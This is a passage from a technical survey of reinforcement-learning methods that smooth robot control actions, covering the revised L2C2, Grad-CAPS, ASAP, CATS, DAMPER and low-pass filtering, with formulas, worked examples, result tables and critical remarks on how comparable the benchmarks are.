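w = λ / (max|u_i| + ν)

Kobayashi chose λ and ν to give a weight of 1 at s and 0.01 at the edge of the neighbourhood. The next state lies on that edge, so the penalty barely limits the difference between consecutive actions. L2C2 smooths the value function in the same way.

In Kobayashi's tests, L2C2 matched or beat the return of the agent without a penalty, though the smoothing was modest. The average change in action fell from 0.084 to 0.075 on a pendulum, from 0.132 to 0.096 on Reacher and from 0.635 to 0.531 on Ant, but rose from 0.157 to 0.174 on Hopper.

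### Why the original L2C2 often failed to smooth

L2C2 did less well in later tests. Ahn and colleagues ran it on five tasks with PPO and SAC, and in six of the ten combinations the actions were rougher than with no penalty. Kobayashi and Yamanaka traced the failure to three faults in how L2C2 implemented its theory.

The weight is almost always near its minimum because it depends on the largest magnitude among the random numbers in u, and with many state variables at least one number is nearly always close to 1 or −1. With 30 variables, the chance that all of them lie between −0.5 and 0.5 is about one in a billion, and the average weight is 0.0103 on a scale from 0.01 to 1. Kobayashi and Yamanaka raise the largest magnitude to a power η that grows with the number of variables. For 30 variables, η is about 27, which turns 0.97 into 0.44. They aim for an average weight of 0.1, but their formula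 for η leaves out ν, and the actual average here is about 0.04, which is still four times the average without η.

The second fault is that the penalty stops working when two outputs differ a lot. L2C2 measures the difference between two action distributions with the squared Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, it equals 1 − exp(−d²/8σ²). Close to the maximum, this curve is flat, so the gradient almost disappears. The revised method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure with no upper limit, which in this case equals d²/2σ². With σ = 0.1, the two compare as follows:

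| Distance between mean actions | Squared Hellinger distance | Its slope | KL divergence | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 50 | 100 |

The third fault is averaging. A Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case, but L2C2 averages the penalty over a batch of states, a compromise that Kobayashi had acknowledged in 2022. The revision replaces the average with

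T · ln Σ exp(ℓ_i / T)

where ℓ_i is the weighted penalty for state i and T is the batch average. Suppose nine states in a batch of ten have a penalty of 0.1 and one has 1.1, so that T is 0.2. In an ordinary average, each state has 10% of the influence on the update. In the new formula, the worst state has 94%.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka suggest that L2C2's good results in earlier studies came indirectly from smoothing the value function. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 experiments, in which removing the value term left the actions just as smooth.

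### The revised L2C2

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the revision on a double pendulum, Hopper and a swimmer with 15 segments, using two algorithms and 20 training runs for each combination. The revision made the actions smoother in all six combinations and raised the return in five. The original barely smoothed the actions. Adding any one of the three corrections to the original helped little, but removing one from the full revision made the results clearly worse. The change to the averaging mattered more than the change to the weights.

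On Ant, varying the strength of the penalty hardly affected the original. In the revision, a stronger penalty made the motion smoother but lowered the return, because the task rewards speed.

They also trained policies in simulation for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, and then ran ten trials of a fixed series of speed commands on the real robot. The usual smoothness terms stayed in the reward, so the trials measure what the loss penalty adds. After 8,000 training iterations, the policy trained with the revised L2C2 followed the commands less accurately than one trained without it. After 20,000, its accuracy was similar, and the robot moved more smoothly, used less energy and put its feet down more gently. In a video demonstration with faster sideways commands and no pauses, the robot fell when running the policy trained without the revised L2C2 and kept walking when running the one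 trained with it.

Several robotics groups had already replaced the original L2C2 with a simpler version that has a constant weight and penalises the squared difference between mean actions. On the Go2, this version did well at 8,000 iterations but got worse by 20,000. The ten trials seem to have used a single trained policy for each method, so some of these differences could come from random variation in training.

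### Grad-CAPS: allowing a steady ramp

CAPS's temporal penalty also applies to changes that a task requires. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed penalising changes in the rate of change instead:

L_T = ‖(a_{t+1} − a_t) − (a_t − a_{t−1})‖

Consider a command that rises steadily and then starts to zigzag: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4.

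| Step | Action | Change from previous step | CAPS penalty | Grad-CAPS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | – |

Both penalties add up to 1.2. Half of the CAPS total comes from the steady rise, while the Grad-CAPS total comes entirely from the three reversals.

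Relative to fast oscillation, Grad-CAPS penalises slow oscillation less than CAPS does. At 50 decisions a second, the CAPS penalty for a command that reverses at every step is 16 times the peak penalty for a 1 Hz sway of the same amplitude. With Grad-CAPS, the ratio is about 250. This is consistent with the result in *Athena-WBC*, where a stronger Grad-CAPS penalty did not remove a slow sway.

A policy can also lower the Grad-CAPS penalty by making all its changes smaller, which would bring back the over-smoothing. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues multiply the penalty by tanh(1/|δ|), where δ = a_{t+1} − a_{t−1} is the net movement over two steps. This factor is close to 1 when the net movement is small and falls towards 0 as it grows, so the penalty is lower when the action is moving a long way in one direction. But for an action between −1 and 1, |δ| is at most 2, so the factor never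 falls below 0.46, and for a net movement of 0.4 it is 0.99. The correction reduces the penalty much more in the paper's examples, where actions change by as much as 15 per step.

Lee and colleagues first had agents follow a square wave and a cosine wave. CAPS scored −18.6 and −20.7, worse than the agent without a penalty (−14.3 and −16.6), because it flattened the waves. Grad-CAPS scored −14.3 and −14.2, and its tracking changed little as they varied the weight from 0.05 to 3. They then used SAC on two harder simulated robots:

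| Penalty | Half-Cheetah: return | Average change of action | Humanoid: return | Average change of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,060 | 0.068 | 7,530 | 0.011 |
| CAPS | 10,126 | 0.041 | 7,076 | 0.007 |
| Grad-CAPS | 13,092 | 0.061 | 8,014 | 0.008 |

On Half-Cheetah, Grad-CAPS kept the return but reduced the average change by only 10%. That measure also counts steady ramps, so it may understate how much zigzagging disappeared. The results were less consistent with the other algorithms, TD3, DDPG and D4PG (a variant of DDPG). In 4 of the 12 algorithm-task combinations, the average change was larger with Grad-CAPS than without a penalty.

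Grad-CAPS needs three consecutive states for each update, but most algorithms store experience in pairs, so adding it to an existing program means changing how the program stores data.

### ASAP: comparing an action with its prediction

CAPS, SR²L and L2C2 compare the policy's output at a real state with its output at an invented one. Kwak and Hwang object that invented states may not match those the robot encounters. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could follow the same preceding state.

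ASAP adds a second output to the policy network, π_P, which predicts the next action from the present state. Two losses connect the prediction and the action:

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π_P(s_{t−1})‖², which adjusts only the action

L_P = ‖π_P(s_{t−1}) − π(s_t)‖², which adjusts only the prediction

The two expressions are equal, but each holds a different output fixed as its target. Separate weights let the designer control how fast the prediction follows the policy and how strongly the prediction pulls the policy back.

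The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the actions that follow a given state. Suppose a state is followed, with equal probability, by one where the policy outputs 0.5 or one where it outputs −0.1. The prediction settles at 0.2, and L_S pulls both actions towards it with a penalty of 0.09 each. If the policy outputs −0.6 in the first state, L_S does not penalise the average rise of 0.8, because that rise is predictable.

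A predictable zigzag also incurs no penalty. The two-valued policy in the tracking task reverses at every step, so π_P can learn to predict each reversal perfectly. ASAP therefore needs a temporal penalty as well, for which it uses a form of Grad-CAPS. This form divides the change in the rate of change by tanh(δ) plus a small constant, so the penalty becomes very large for a zigzag with no net movement.

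Even so, when Kwak and Hwang fine-tuned trained SAC policies with only the prediction loss, the smoothness score fell by 15% on average over four tasks, with little change in return. SAC's random exploration is a likely source of the unpredictable variation that the loss removed.

They next combined Grad-CAPS with different spatial penalties, using PPO:

| Spatial penalty added to Grad-CAPS | Hopper: return | Smoothness score | Walker: return | Smoothness score |
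|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,963 | 0.241 | 2,659 | 0.541 |
| CAPS | 2,264 | 0.201 | 2,303 | 0.467 |
| L2C2 | 2,925 | 0.227 | 2,500 | 0.519 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 |

The ASAP term gave the smoothest actions on both robots. But in the same paper's main benchmark, Grad-CAPS alone had a smoothness score of 0.342 on Walker, matching ASAP, with a return of only 1,967. The settings probably differed between the two experiments. ASAP's advantage over Grad-CAPS on Walker may lie more in return than in smoothness.

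On a simulated arm reaching for a target, ASAP reduced the average distance to the target from 0.90 to 0.62 cm and the smoothness score by 31%. When the arm had to lift a cube, the score fell by 60% and the average return hardly changed, but the spread between runs doubled. Kwak and Hwang attribute the wider spread to reduced exploration, which left some of the agents poorly trained.

### The penalties side by side

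CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP are now common baselines, for example in *DAMPER*. Ahn and colleagues compared these four with their own method, CATS, over ten training runs per combination. CATS keeps only CAPS's temporal penalty and increases its weight during training. The table gives the smoothness scores of the four older methods on the three walking and hopping robots.

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | CAPS | L2C2 | Grad-CAPS | ASAP |
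|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1.46 | 1.22 | 1.52 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Hopper, PPO | 1.16 | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Walker, PPO | 1.68 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Ant, SAC | 2.29 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 1.38 |
| Hopper, SAC | 1.51 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Walker, SAC | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

ASAP had the smoothest actions of the four in every row. The comparison is not fully independent, because Kwak and Hwang are among its authors and the settings for all four methods came from their earlier paper. CAPS worked much better with PPO than with SAC on Hopper and Walker. Reward scale could explain this, because SAC's actor maximises Q in the task's own units, while PPO implementations usually normalise the advantages.

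With PPO on Ant, ASAP's return was 2,807, about twice the 1,411 without a penalty, but with SAC all four methods had lower returns than the plain algorithm, some only slightly. On LunarLander with PPO, all four lowered the return and made the actions slightly rougher.

The methods Ahn and colleagues timed, including CATS and a special network called LipsNet++, lengthened PPO training on Walker by 20% to 84% and added one to four settings to tune. The four penalties in the table add no computation after training, because the robot runs an ordinary policy network.

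## Smoothing a policy without losing return

The penalties on a policy's outputs raised the return in some experiments and lowered it in others. With ASAP, for example, the four-legged Ant's return doubled under PPO but fell slightly under SAC. Two methods from autumn 2026 try to avoid lowering the return. CATS penalises changes in action only along the robot's own path and gradually strengthens the penalty during training. DAMPER adjusts each training update so that smoothing does not conflict with increasing the return.

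### Why smoothing lowers return, and why it can raise it

Smoothing lowers return when a task needs quick changes in action. On Ant, for example, Kobayashi and Yamanaka's stronger penalties lowered the return because the task rewards speed. A strong penalty early in training can also keep the actions nearly constant before the agent has learned which changes earn reward.

In the paper that introduced PAVE, Lee and colleagues describe a further conflict. If the critic's estimates are jagged, their gradient pulls the actor towards different actions in neighbouring states, while the penalty pulls it towards similar ones. The actor then loses some return as it reduces the penalty.

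Smoothing raises return when rapid changes in action were reducing it. Many simulated robots lose reward for effort, and a robot that trembles follows its target less accurately. On the four-legged Go2, Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that smoothing improved tracking of low-speed commands. The policy with a weak smoothing penalty got worse late in training, and they suggest that the stronger penalty steadied training by limiting exploration.

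Measuring return only in an undisturbed simulation also understates the benefit of smoothing. *POISE*'s critic penalty lowered return on the one-legged Hopper by 11% under normal conditions. The paper tested policies with every action held for four steps, a crude imitation of a slow controller. In this test, its Hopper policy lost 42% of its return, while the comparison policies lost at least 81%.

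### Changes along the path and changes from noise

Ahn and colleagues, who developed CATS, begin by separating two causes of a changing action. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the policy's actions change with each observed variable. If the policy observes the true state s, its action a changes at the rate

da/dt = J · ds/dt

If sensor noise ε adds to the state, the rate becomes

da/dt = J · ds/dt + J · dε/dt

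The first term depends on J only in the direction the state is moving. Noise can point in any direction, so limiting the second term in general requires J to be small in every direction.

Suppose the state has two variables, x and y, and the policy is a = 2x + 10y. In normal motion only x changes, at 0.5 per second, so the action changes by 1 per second. If noise makes the reading of y drift at 0.5 per second, the action changes by another 5 per second. A temporal penalty compares the policy's outputs at consecutive states, so it shrinks the coefficient of 2 but not the 10. A spatial penalty shrinks both, but the robot may need the coefficient of 10 to recover when a push actually changes y.

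Ahn and colleagues give another reason to expect a temporal penalty to reduce return less than a spatial one. Repeating an action in the next state often loses little return, but another state equally close to the current one may need a quite different action.

A purely temporal penalty appears to leave the policy sensitive to noise, so CAPS adds a spatial penalty, as do several later methods. CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness) omits the spatial penalty.

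### How a temporal penalty can reduce sensitivity to noise

Suppose two states, u and v, can both lead to the same next state s′. The temporal penalty pulls π(u) towards π(s′), and it pulls π(v) towards π(s′) as well. Indirectly, it pulls π(u) and π(v) together. Ahn and colleagues prove a bound on this effect using two averages:

L_T = E‖π(s) − π(s′)‖²

L_S = E‖π(u) − π(v)‖²

The temporal penalty L_T averages over consecutive states s and s′. L_S averages over next states s′ and over pairs of states u and v, drawn independently from the states that lead to s′.

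Fix one next state s′ and let m be the average action over the states that lead to it. The average squared distance of those actions from π(s′) splits into their spread around m and the distance from m to π(s′):

E‖π(u) − π(s′)‖² = E‖π(u) − m‖² + ‖m − π(s′)‖²

The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their spread:

E‖π(u) − π(v)‖² = 2E‖π(u) − m‖²

Combining the two equations and averaging over s′ gives

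L_S = 2L_T − 2E‖m − π(s′)‖² ≤ 2L_T

For example, suppose two equally likely states, with actions 0.4 and 0.8, lead to s′, where the action is 0.5. The temporal penalty is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05. Two independent draws give different states half the time, so L_S is 0.16/2 = 0.08, which is below the limit of 0.1.

The bound does not cover nearby states that have no possible next state in common. To get spatial smoothness from it, Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often share possible next states. If every state could be reached from only one other, u and v would always be identical, and L_S would be zero even for a policy very sensitive to noise. In a simulator without random forces, this overlap depends on the randomness of the policy's actions, which may not cover every direction of sensor error.

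The test of this effect used 10,000 recorded episodes for each policy. It grouped transitions with nearly the same next state and compared the actions that led to those states. With PPO, CATS reduced the average squared difference between these actions from 0.384 to 0.006 on Hopper and from 0.535 to 0.038 on the two-legged Walker. These figures agree with the theory, but any policy whose actions vary less everywhere would show a similar reduction.

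A more direct test is to add noise to the observations. Under this noise, the actions of CATS policies changed about as little as those of several methods with explicit spatial penalties, except with SAC on LunarLander. Ahn and colleagues then widened the overlap by adding noise to the next state inside the penalty. This made the policy less sensitive on LunarLander and the pendulum, but it also lowered the return.

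### Raising the penalty during training

After k of K training steps, CATS minimises

L_RL + (k/K) λ L_T

where L_RL is the algorithm's usual policy loss. The weight on the penalty rises in a straight line from zero to λ.

The tracking task shows why this could help. A penalised policy in that task closes a fraction 1/(1 + w/(2c)) of each gap, where w is the current weight and c is the curvature of the critic's estimate. An untrained critic is nearly flat, so suppose c grows from 0.1 to 10 during training, and λ is 1.

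| Training completed | Curvature c | Gap closed with constant weight | Gap closed with rising weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 17% | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 100% | 10 | 95% | 95% |

Both policies end up the same in this calculation, but the one with a constant weight barely responds to the gap early on. In a harder task, it might never find the actions that earn the most reward.

Ahn and colleagues compared the rising weight with a constant weight of λ and with a constant weight of λ/2, which equals the rising weight's average. The figures after ± are the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs.

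| Task and algorithm | Return: constant λ/2 | Return: constant λ | Return: rising | Smoothness score: λ/2 | Smoothness score: λ | Smoothness score: rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 3,024 ± 304 | 2,973 ± 142 | 2,973 ± 140 | 0.163 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2,784 ± 639 | 2,664 ± 687 | 3,002 ± 488 | 0.266 | 0.211 | 0.222 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,777 ± 339 | 3,188 ± 1,058 | 4,071 ± 614 | 0.459 | 0.342 | 0.407 |
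| Ant, SAC | 3,129 ± 556 | 2,572 ± 479 | 4,251 ± 471 | 0.532 | 0.290 | 0.557 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,807 ± 607 | 2,893 ± 439 | 3,046 ± 514 | 0.314 | 0.262 | 0.259 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,465 ± 265 | 4,362 ± 649 | 4,714 ± 314 | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.419 |

The rising weight had the highest average return in five of the six rows, but the intervals are separate only for SAC on Ant. That row is good evidence for the rising weight, because the constant λ/2 gave almost the same smoothness but a return more than 1,100 lower. With PPO on Ant, a full-strength penalty from the start did no harm, and all three versions had about twice plain PPO's return of 1,411.

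With PPO, the rising weight also made the policy less sensitive to noise than the constant λ/2 did. At the highest noise level tested, the difference was 25% on Ant and 19% on Hopper.

### CATS in simulation

CATS lowered the smoothness score by an average of 63.2% across five tasks and two algorithms. The reduction ranged from 7% on LunarLander to 91% on Ant, both with PPO.

| Task and algorithm | Return: no penalty | Return: CATS | Smoothness score: no penalty | Smoothness score: CATS |
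|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1,411 ± 506 | 2,973 ± 140 | 1.46 | 0.13 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 ± 685 | 3,002 ± 488 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 221 ± 29 | 227 ± 14 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −218 ± 66 | −184 ± 13 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 ± 582 | 4,071 ± 614 | 1.68 | 0.41 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,656 ± 675 | 4,251 ± 471 | 2.29 | 0.56 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 ± 702 | 3,046 ± 514 | 1.51 | 0.26 |
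| LunarLander, SAC | 275.9 ± 6.1 | 278.2 ± 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Pendulum, SAC | −149.3 ± 1.4 | −149.0 ± 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 ± 676 | 4,714 ± 314 | 1.27 | 0.42 |

CATS had the higher average return in every row, but the return intervals overlap in all of them except Ant with PPO. The table is therefore stronger evidence that CATS seldom reduces return much than that it increases return. Even the gain on Ant may be partly due to a weak baseline, because plain PPO's return there was less than half of plain SAC's.

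Unequal tuning favours CATS over the older penalties. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ with equal budgets but left the older penalties at their settings from the ASAP paper. For each of these two tuned methods, they chose the smoothest setting whose average return was no lower than the bottom of the plain algorithm's confidence interval, so the selection itself helped to preserve return.

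CATS was the only method that never lowered the average return on Ant, Hopper or Walker. ASAP lowered it in only one case, from 3,656 to 3,588 on Ant with SAC, where both intervals are wider than ±600.

In a separate experiment on Hopper and Walker, Ahn and colleagues compared penalties at equal smoothness, which removes much of the advantage of a well-chosen weight. They increased the weights of CAPS's temporal penalty alone, its spatial penalty alone, and the LipsNet++ penalty, then compared policies with smoothness scores near 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but the temporal penalty kept substantially more of the return under strong smoothing. This is the best evidence that the direction of the constraint matters, although it covers only two robots.

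The noise tests used the same two robots. Each observed variable received random noise of up to σ times its usual standard deviation. At every noise level, CATS had a higher average return and smoother actions than the plain algorithm, but its lead shrank as the noise grew. With SAC on Hopper, the plain algorithm's smoothness score (lower is smoother) was 5.8 times that of CATS without noise and 1.8 times at σ = 0.5.

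The results for Walker with PPO include one case where CAPS overtook CATS:

| Method | Return: σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | Smoothness score: σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3,510 | 3,301 | 1,652 | 1.68 | 2.23 | 2.31 |
| CAPS | 3,626 | 3,831 | 2,398 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| CATS | 4,071 | 3,588 | 2,427 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

At high noise, CAPS was slightly smoother. Its explicit spatial penalty may be the reason, but the confidence intervals overlap.

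### Trials on a real arm

Ahn and colleagues also tried CAPS and CATS on the real Franka arm that plain PPO could not hold near its target. For that task, called Reach, they recorded how often the arm stayed within 10 cm of the target as well as within 5 cm. For each method and task, they used the single policy that had succeeded most often in simulation.

| Method | Reach, within 5 cm | Reach, within 10 cm | Place Cube | Smoothness score, Reach | Smoothness score, Place Cube |
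|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 of 36 | 3 of 36 | 4 of 10 | 6.10 | 0.98 |
| CAPS | 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 6 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| CATS | 6 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 5 of 10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Both penalties removed nearly all the oscillation, and both clearly helped the arm stay within 10 cm. The difference between CATS and CAPS at that distance is about two standard errors. Because there was only one policy per method, that difference could come from the particular policies as much as from the penalties. Ten trials are too few to rank the methods on Place Cube.

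In simulation, CATS policies held the arm within 5 cm of the target every time. On the real arm, the chosen policy did so for one target in six, even though its commands were smooth. Oscillation therefore caused only part of the gap between simulation and reality.

### DAMPER: removing the part of smoothing that opposes return

CATS still adds the two losses together, so in any single update the smoothing gradient can pull against the return gradient. *DAMPER* uses the same temporal penalty but combines the gradients differently. Let g_R be the gradient of the usual policy loss and g_T the gradient of the temporal penalty. They conflict if their dot product g_R·g_T is negative. In that case, DAMPER removes the part of g_T that opposes g_R:

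g̃_T = g_T − (g_R·g_T / ‖g_R‖²) g_R

If the gradients do not conflict, g̃_T is simply g_T. The update then uses

g = g_R + (S/‖g_T‖) g̃_T, with S = min(‖g_T‖, ‖g_R‖)^(1−η) · ‖g_R‖^η

The setting η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 0, DAMPER shortens only the smoothing gradients that are longer than the return gradient. At η = 1, it scales every smoothing gradient to the length of the return gradient, including very short ones. DAMPER bases the scaling on the smoothing gradient's length before projection, so a gradient still contributes less after projection removes its conflict with the return gradient.

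Suppose a policy has two parameters, with gradients g_R = (10, 0) and g_T = (−3, 4). The gradients conflict because their dot product is −30. The projection adds (3, 0) to g_T, which gives (0, 4). Training moves the parameters against the combined gradient g, so for a small step the policy loss falls at rate g_R·g and the temporal penalty falls at rate g_T·g.

| Update | Combined gradient | Progress on policy loss | Progress on smoothness |
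|---|---|---|---|
| Return gradient alone | (10, 0) | 100 | −30 |
| Sum with weight 1 | (7, 4) | 70 | −5 |
| Sum with weight 4 | (−2, 16) | −20 | 70 |
| DAMPER, η = 0 | (10, 4) | 100 | −14 |
| DAMPER, η = 1 | (10, 8) | 100 | 2 |

Adding the smoothness gradient to the return gradient with a weight of 1 loses 30% of the progress on the policy loss, and a weight of 4 makes the loss worse. DAMPER keeps all of the progress. At η = 0, the actions still get rougher, but less than with the return gradient alone. At η = 1, the step improves both the policy loss and smoothness.

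The scaling matters most when the smoothing gradient is short. If the two gradients are perpendicular and g_T is a hundredth as long as g_R, adding them unscaled with a weight of 1 turns the update by about 0.6 degrees. With scaling and η = 1, the update turns by 45 degrees. Scaling also means that the pressure to smooth need not fade as the actions become smooth, whereas with an ordinary penalty it would.

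*DAMPER* proves that a small enough gradient step always lowers the policy loss. The proof assumes a fixed critic and a fixed batch of data, and the policy loss reflects the critic's estimate of return, not the actual return. Over many updates, the critic changes and the smoother policy collects different data, so giving the policy loss priority in each update does not guarantee that smoothing will not reduce the final return.

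### What DAMPER achieved

*DAMPER* tested the method on six tasks with TD3 and SAC, with five training runs per combination. Each cell gives the value without a penalty, then the value with DAMPER.

| Task | TD3: return | TD3: smoothness score | SAC: return | SAC: smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 206 → 266 | 1.82 → 0.31 | 163 → 282 | 0.40 → 0.10 |
| Pendulum | −158 → −155 | 2.31 → 0.46 | −150 → −157 | 0.48 → 0.34 |
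| Reacher | −3.34 → −3.63 | 0.050 → 0.048 | −3.49 → −3.57 | 0.053 → 0.038 |
| Ant | 4,749 → 5,281 | 2.04 → 1.26 | 5,001 → 4,564 | 1.94 → 1.21 |
| Hopper | 3,604 → 3,078 | 3.06 → 0.24 | 3,059 → 3,384 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| Walker | 4,596 → 4,275 | 1.94 → 0.35 | 4,771 → 4,402 | 0.75 → 0.27 |

The actions became smoother in all 12 combinations, and DAMPER's were the smoothest of the methods compared in eight. But average return fell in seven of the 12, even though the method prioritises return. Some of the gains in return may also partly reflect weak baselines. Plain SAC earned only 163 on LunarLander in this comparison, whereas Kwak and Hwang, Ahn and colleagues and *POISE* all report between 265 and 279 for it. DAMPER's 282 is hardly an improvement on those figures.

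When the scaled smoothing gradient was added without projection, the TD3 return on Hopper collapsed to 317, with a nearly perfect smoothness score of 0.053. On Walker, the return fell from 4,275 to 3,575. Projecting at every update, even when the gradients agreed, lowered the Walker return to 3,525 because it discarded useful smoothing along with the harmful part.

*DAMPER* also tried 20 constant weights between 0.05 and 1 for the ordinary temporal penalty with TD3. DAMPER gave smoother actions than all of them on five of the six tasks. On Hopper, the smoothest ordinary setting scored 0.714 with a return of 3,338, against 0.240 and 3,078 for DAMPER. The smoothest weight on each task was between 0.8 and 0.95, near the top of the range, so weights above 1 might have been smoother still. The comparison therefore does not establish that an ordinary penalty cannot match DAMPER. DAMPER's own setting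 also varied by task, from 0 on Ant and on Hopper with SAC to 0.8 or 1 elsewhere.

### Rankings that change between papers

Smoothness scores differ too much between papers to compare directly, so the table gives the percentage change from each paper's own unpenalised agent. A negative number means smoother actions.

| Source | ASAP: Hopper, SAC | ASAP: Walker, SAC | ASAP: LunarLander, TD3 | ASAP: Pendulum, TD3 | PAVE: Walker, TD3 |
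|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and Hwang | −42% | −30% | – | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues | −48% | −26% | +14% | +24% | −36% |
| *DAMPER* | −10% | +2% | −26% | −13% | +3% |
| Ahn and colleagues | −57% | −37% | – | – | – |
| *POISE* | −40% | −26% | +7% | +20% | −18% |

With SAC, ASAP is one of the best methods in four of the papers but barely smooths the policy on Walker in the fifth. With TD3, ASAP produced rougher policies on LunarLander and the pendulum than training without a penalty in two papers, but smoother ones in *DAMPER*. PAVE improved smoothness on Walker by more than a third in its own paper, but not at all in *DAMPER*.

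The disagreement among the three papers with TD3 results is more likely due to random variation between runs, along with small differences in software, than to differences in settings. *DAMPER* and *POISE* both took their settings for ASAP and PAVE from Lee and colleagues, and all three papers used five training runs.

Kwak and Hwang developed ASAP with PPO and SAC, and the later papers used the same weights for TD3 as for SAC, which may explain why ASAP does poorly with TD3 in general. On LunarLander and the pendulum, where ASAP did worst, the weights were also much smaller than on the walking robots.

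ASAP, PAVE and CATS come from one research group at Kyung Hee University, and each paper reports that its own new method performed best overall. Lee and colleagues built on the ASAP code, and *DAMPER* built on their version, so an error in the ASAP code could affect several papers. Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the revised L2C2 more independently, using different code. They ran each combination 20 times and tested for statistical significance, but they did not include ASAP, PAVE or Grad-CAPS.

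The reported standard deviations are not comparable either. For plain TD3 on the pendulum, *DAMPER* reports a return of −157.6 with a standard deviation of 84, and *POISE* reports −154.5 with a standard deviation of 0.78. The larger standard deviation probably includes differences between test episodes, such as easier or harder starting positions, which makes it hard to tell how consistent the training runs were.

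Much of the advantage of the newer methods may come from tuning the penalty weight. The constant penalty in the CATS ablation is essentially CAPS's temporal term with a newly tuned weight. With SAC on Hopper, it scored 0.262 at a return of 2,893, while CAPS with borrowed settings scored 1.235 at 2,856. *DAMPER* reports a similar result on Ant with TD3, where the ordinary temporal penalty with a weight of 0.75 beat CAPS, Grad-CAPS, ASAP, L2C2 and PAVE on both return and smoothness. That weight was chosen after the results were known, and the penalty did less well on Reacher and Walker. Still, a new smoothing method has to beat a tuned temporal penalty to show that its added complexity is an improvement.

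## Networks and filters that limit how fast actions change

A smoothing penalty discourages abrupt actions but still allows them if they earn enough reward. An engineer can instead build a limit into the controller. The simplest way is to put a low-pass filter, which weakens fast changes, between the policy and the motors:

y_t = 0.8 y_{t−1} + 0.2 a_t

Here a_t is the policy's action and y_t is the command the motor receives. At each step, the command moves 20% of the way towards the new action. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the command cannot change by more than 0.4 in one step.

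### Smoothness in exchange for delay

If the policy alternates between 1 and −1, the filtered command alternates between about 0.11 and −0.11. But if the policy changes its action from 0 to 1 and keeps it there, the filtered command has covered only 67% of the change after five steps. A heavier filter removes more oscillation but also adds more delay.

| Weight on the previous command | Alternating ±1 becomes | Share of a lasting change after five steps | Lag behind a steady rise |
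|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.33 | 97% | 1 step |
| 0.8 | ±0.11 | 67% | 4 steps |
| 0.9 | ±0.05 | 41% | 9 steps |

De Cooman and colleagues describe an alternative in which the policy chooses the change in the command instead of the command itself. If the command is y_t = y_{t−1} + 0.1a_t, a policy whose output a_t alternates between 1 and −1 moves the command by only 0.05 to either side of its average, but going from full reverse to full forward takes 20 steps.

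### Why a filter can destabilise a trained policy

A policy learns during training how the machine responds to its actions, and adding a filter afterwards changes that response. In the tracking task, where the ideal policy a = s closes the gap s in one step, the filter makes the same policy overshoot the goal by 48% of the original gap. The command then swings back and forth before settling.

The effect is worse if the machine is unstable. Suppose the gap grows by 30% per step when the agent does nothing, as the lean of a falling pole would:

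s_{t+1} = 1.3 s_t − y_t

Without a filter, the policy a = 1.3s closes the gap at once. With the filter and any policy of the form a = ks, substituting y_t = 1.3s_t − s_{t+1} into the filter's equation gives

s_{t+1} = (2.1 − 0.2k) s_t − 1.04 s_{t−1}

The solutions combine powers of two numbers whose product is 1.04 for every value of k, so at least one of the numbers has magnitude greater than 1 and the gap grows. With k = 1.3, the gap oscillates, with swings that widen by about 2% per step.

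Retraining with the filter in place helps only if the policy can observe the filter's state. Christmann and colleagues point out that a filter has memory, so the current observation no longer determines how the machine will respond, which breaks the Markov assumption. A policy that also observes the previous command can use a_t = 6.5s_t − 4y_{t−1}, which makes y_t equal to 1.3s_t and closes the gap again, but it does this by cancelling the filter. Starting from rest, its raw action is five times as large as the action it needed before, so if actions cannot exceed 1, it works only for gaps up to about 0.15. Christmann and colleagues also warn that filtering can make the policy's raw outputs oscillate more.

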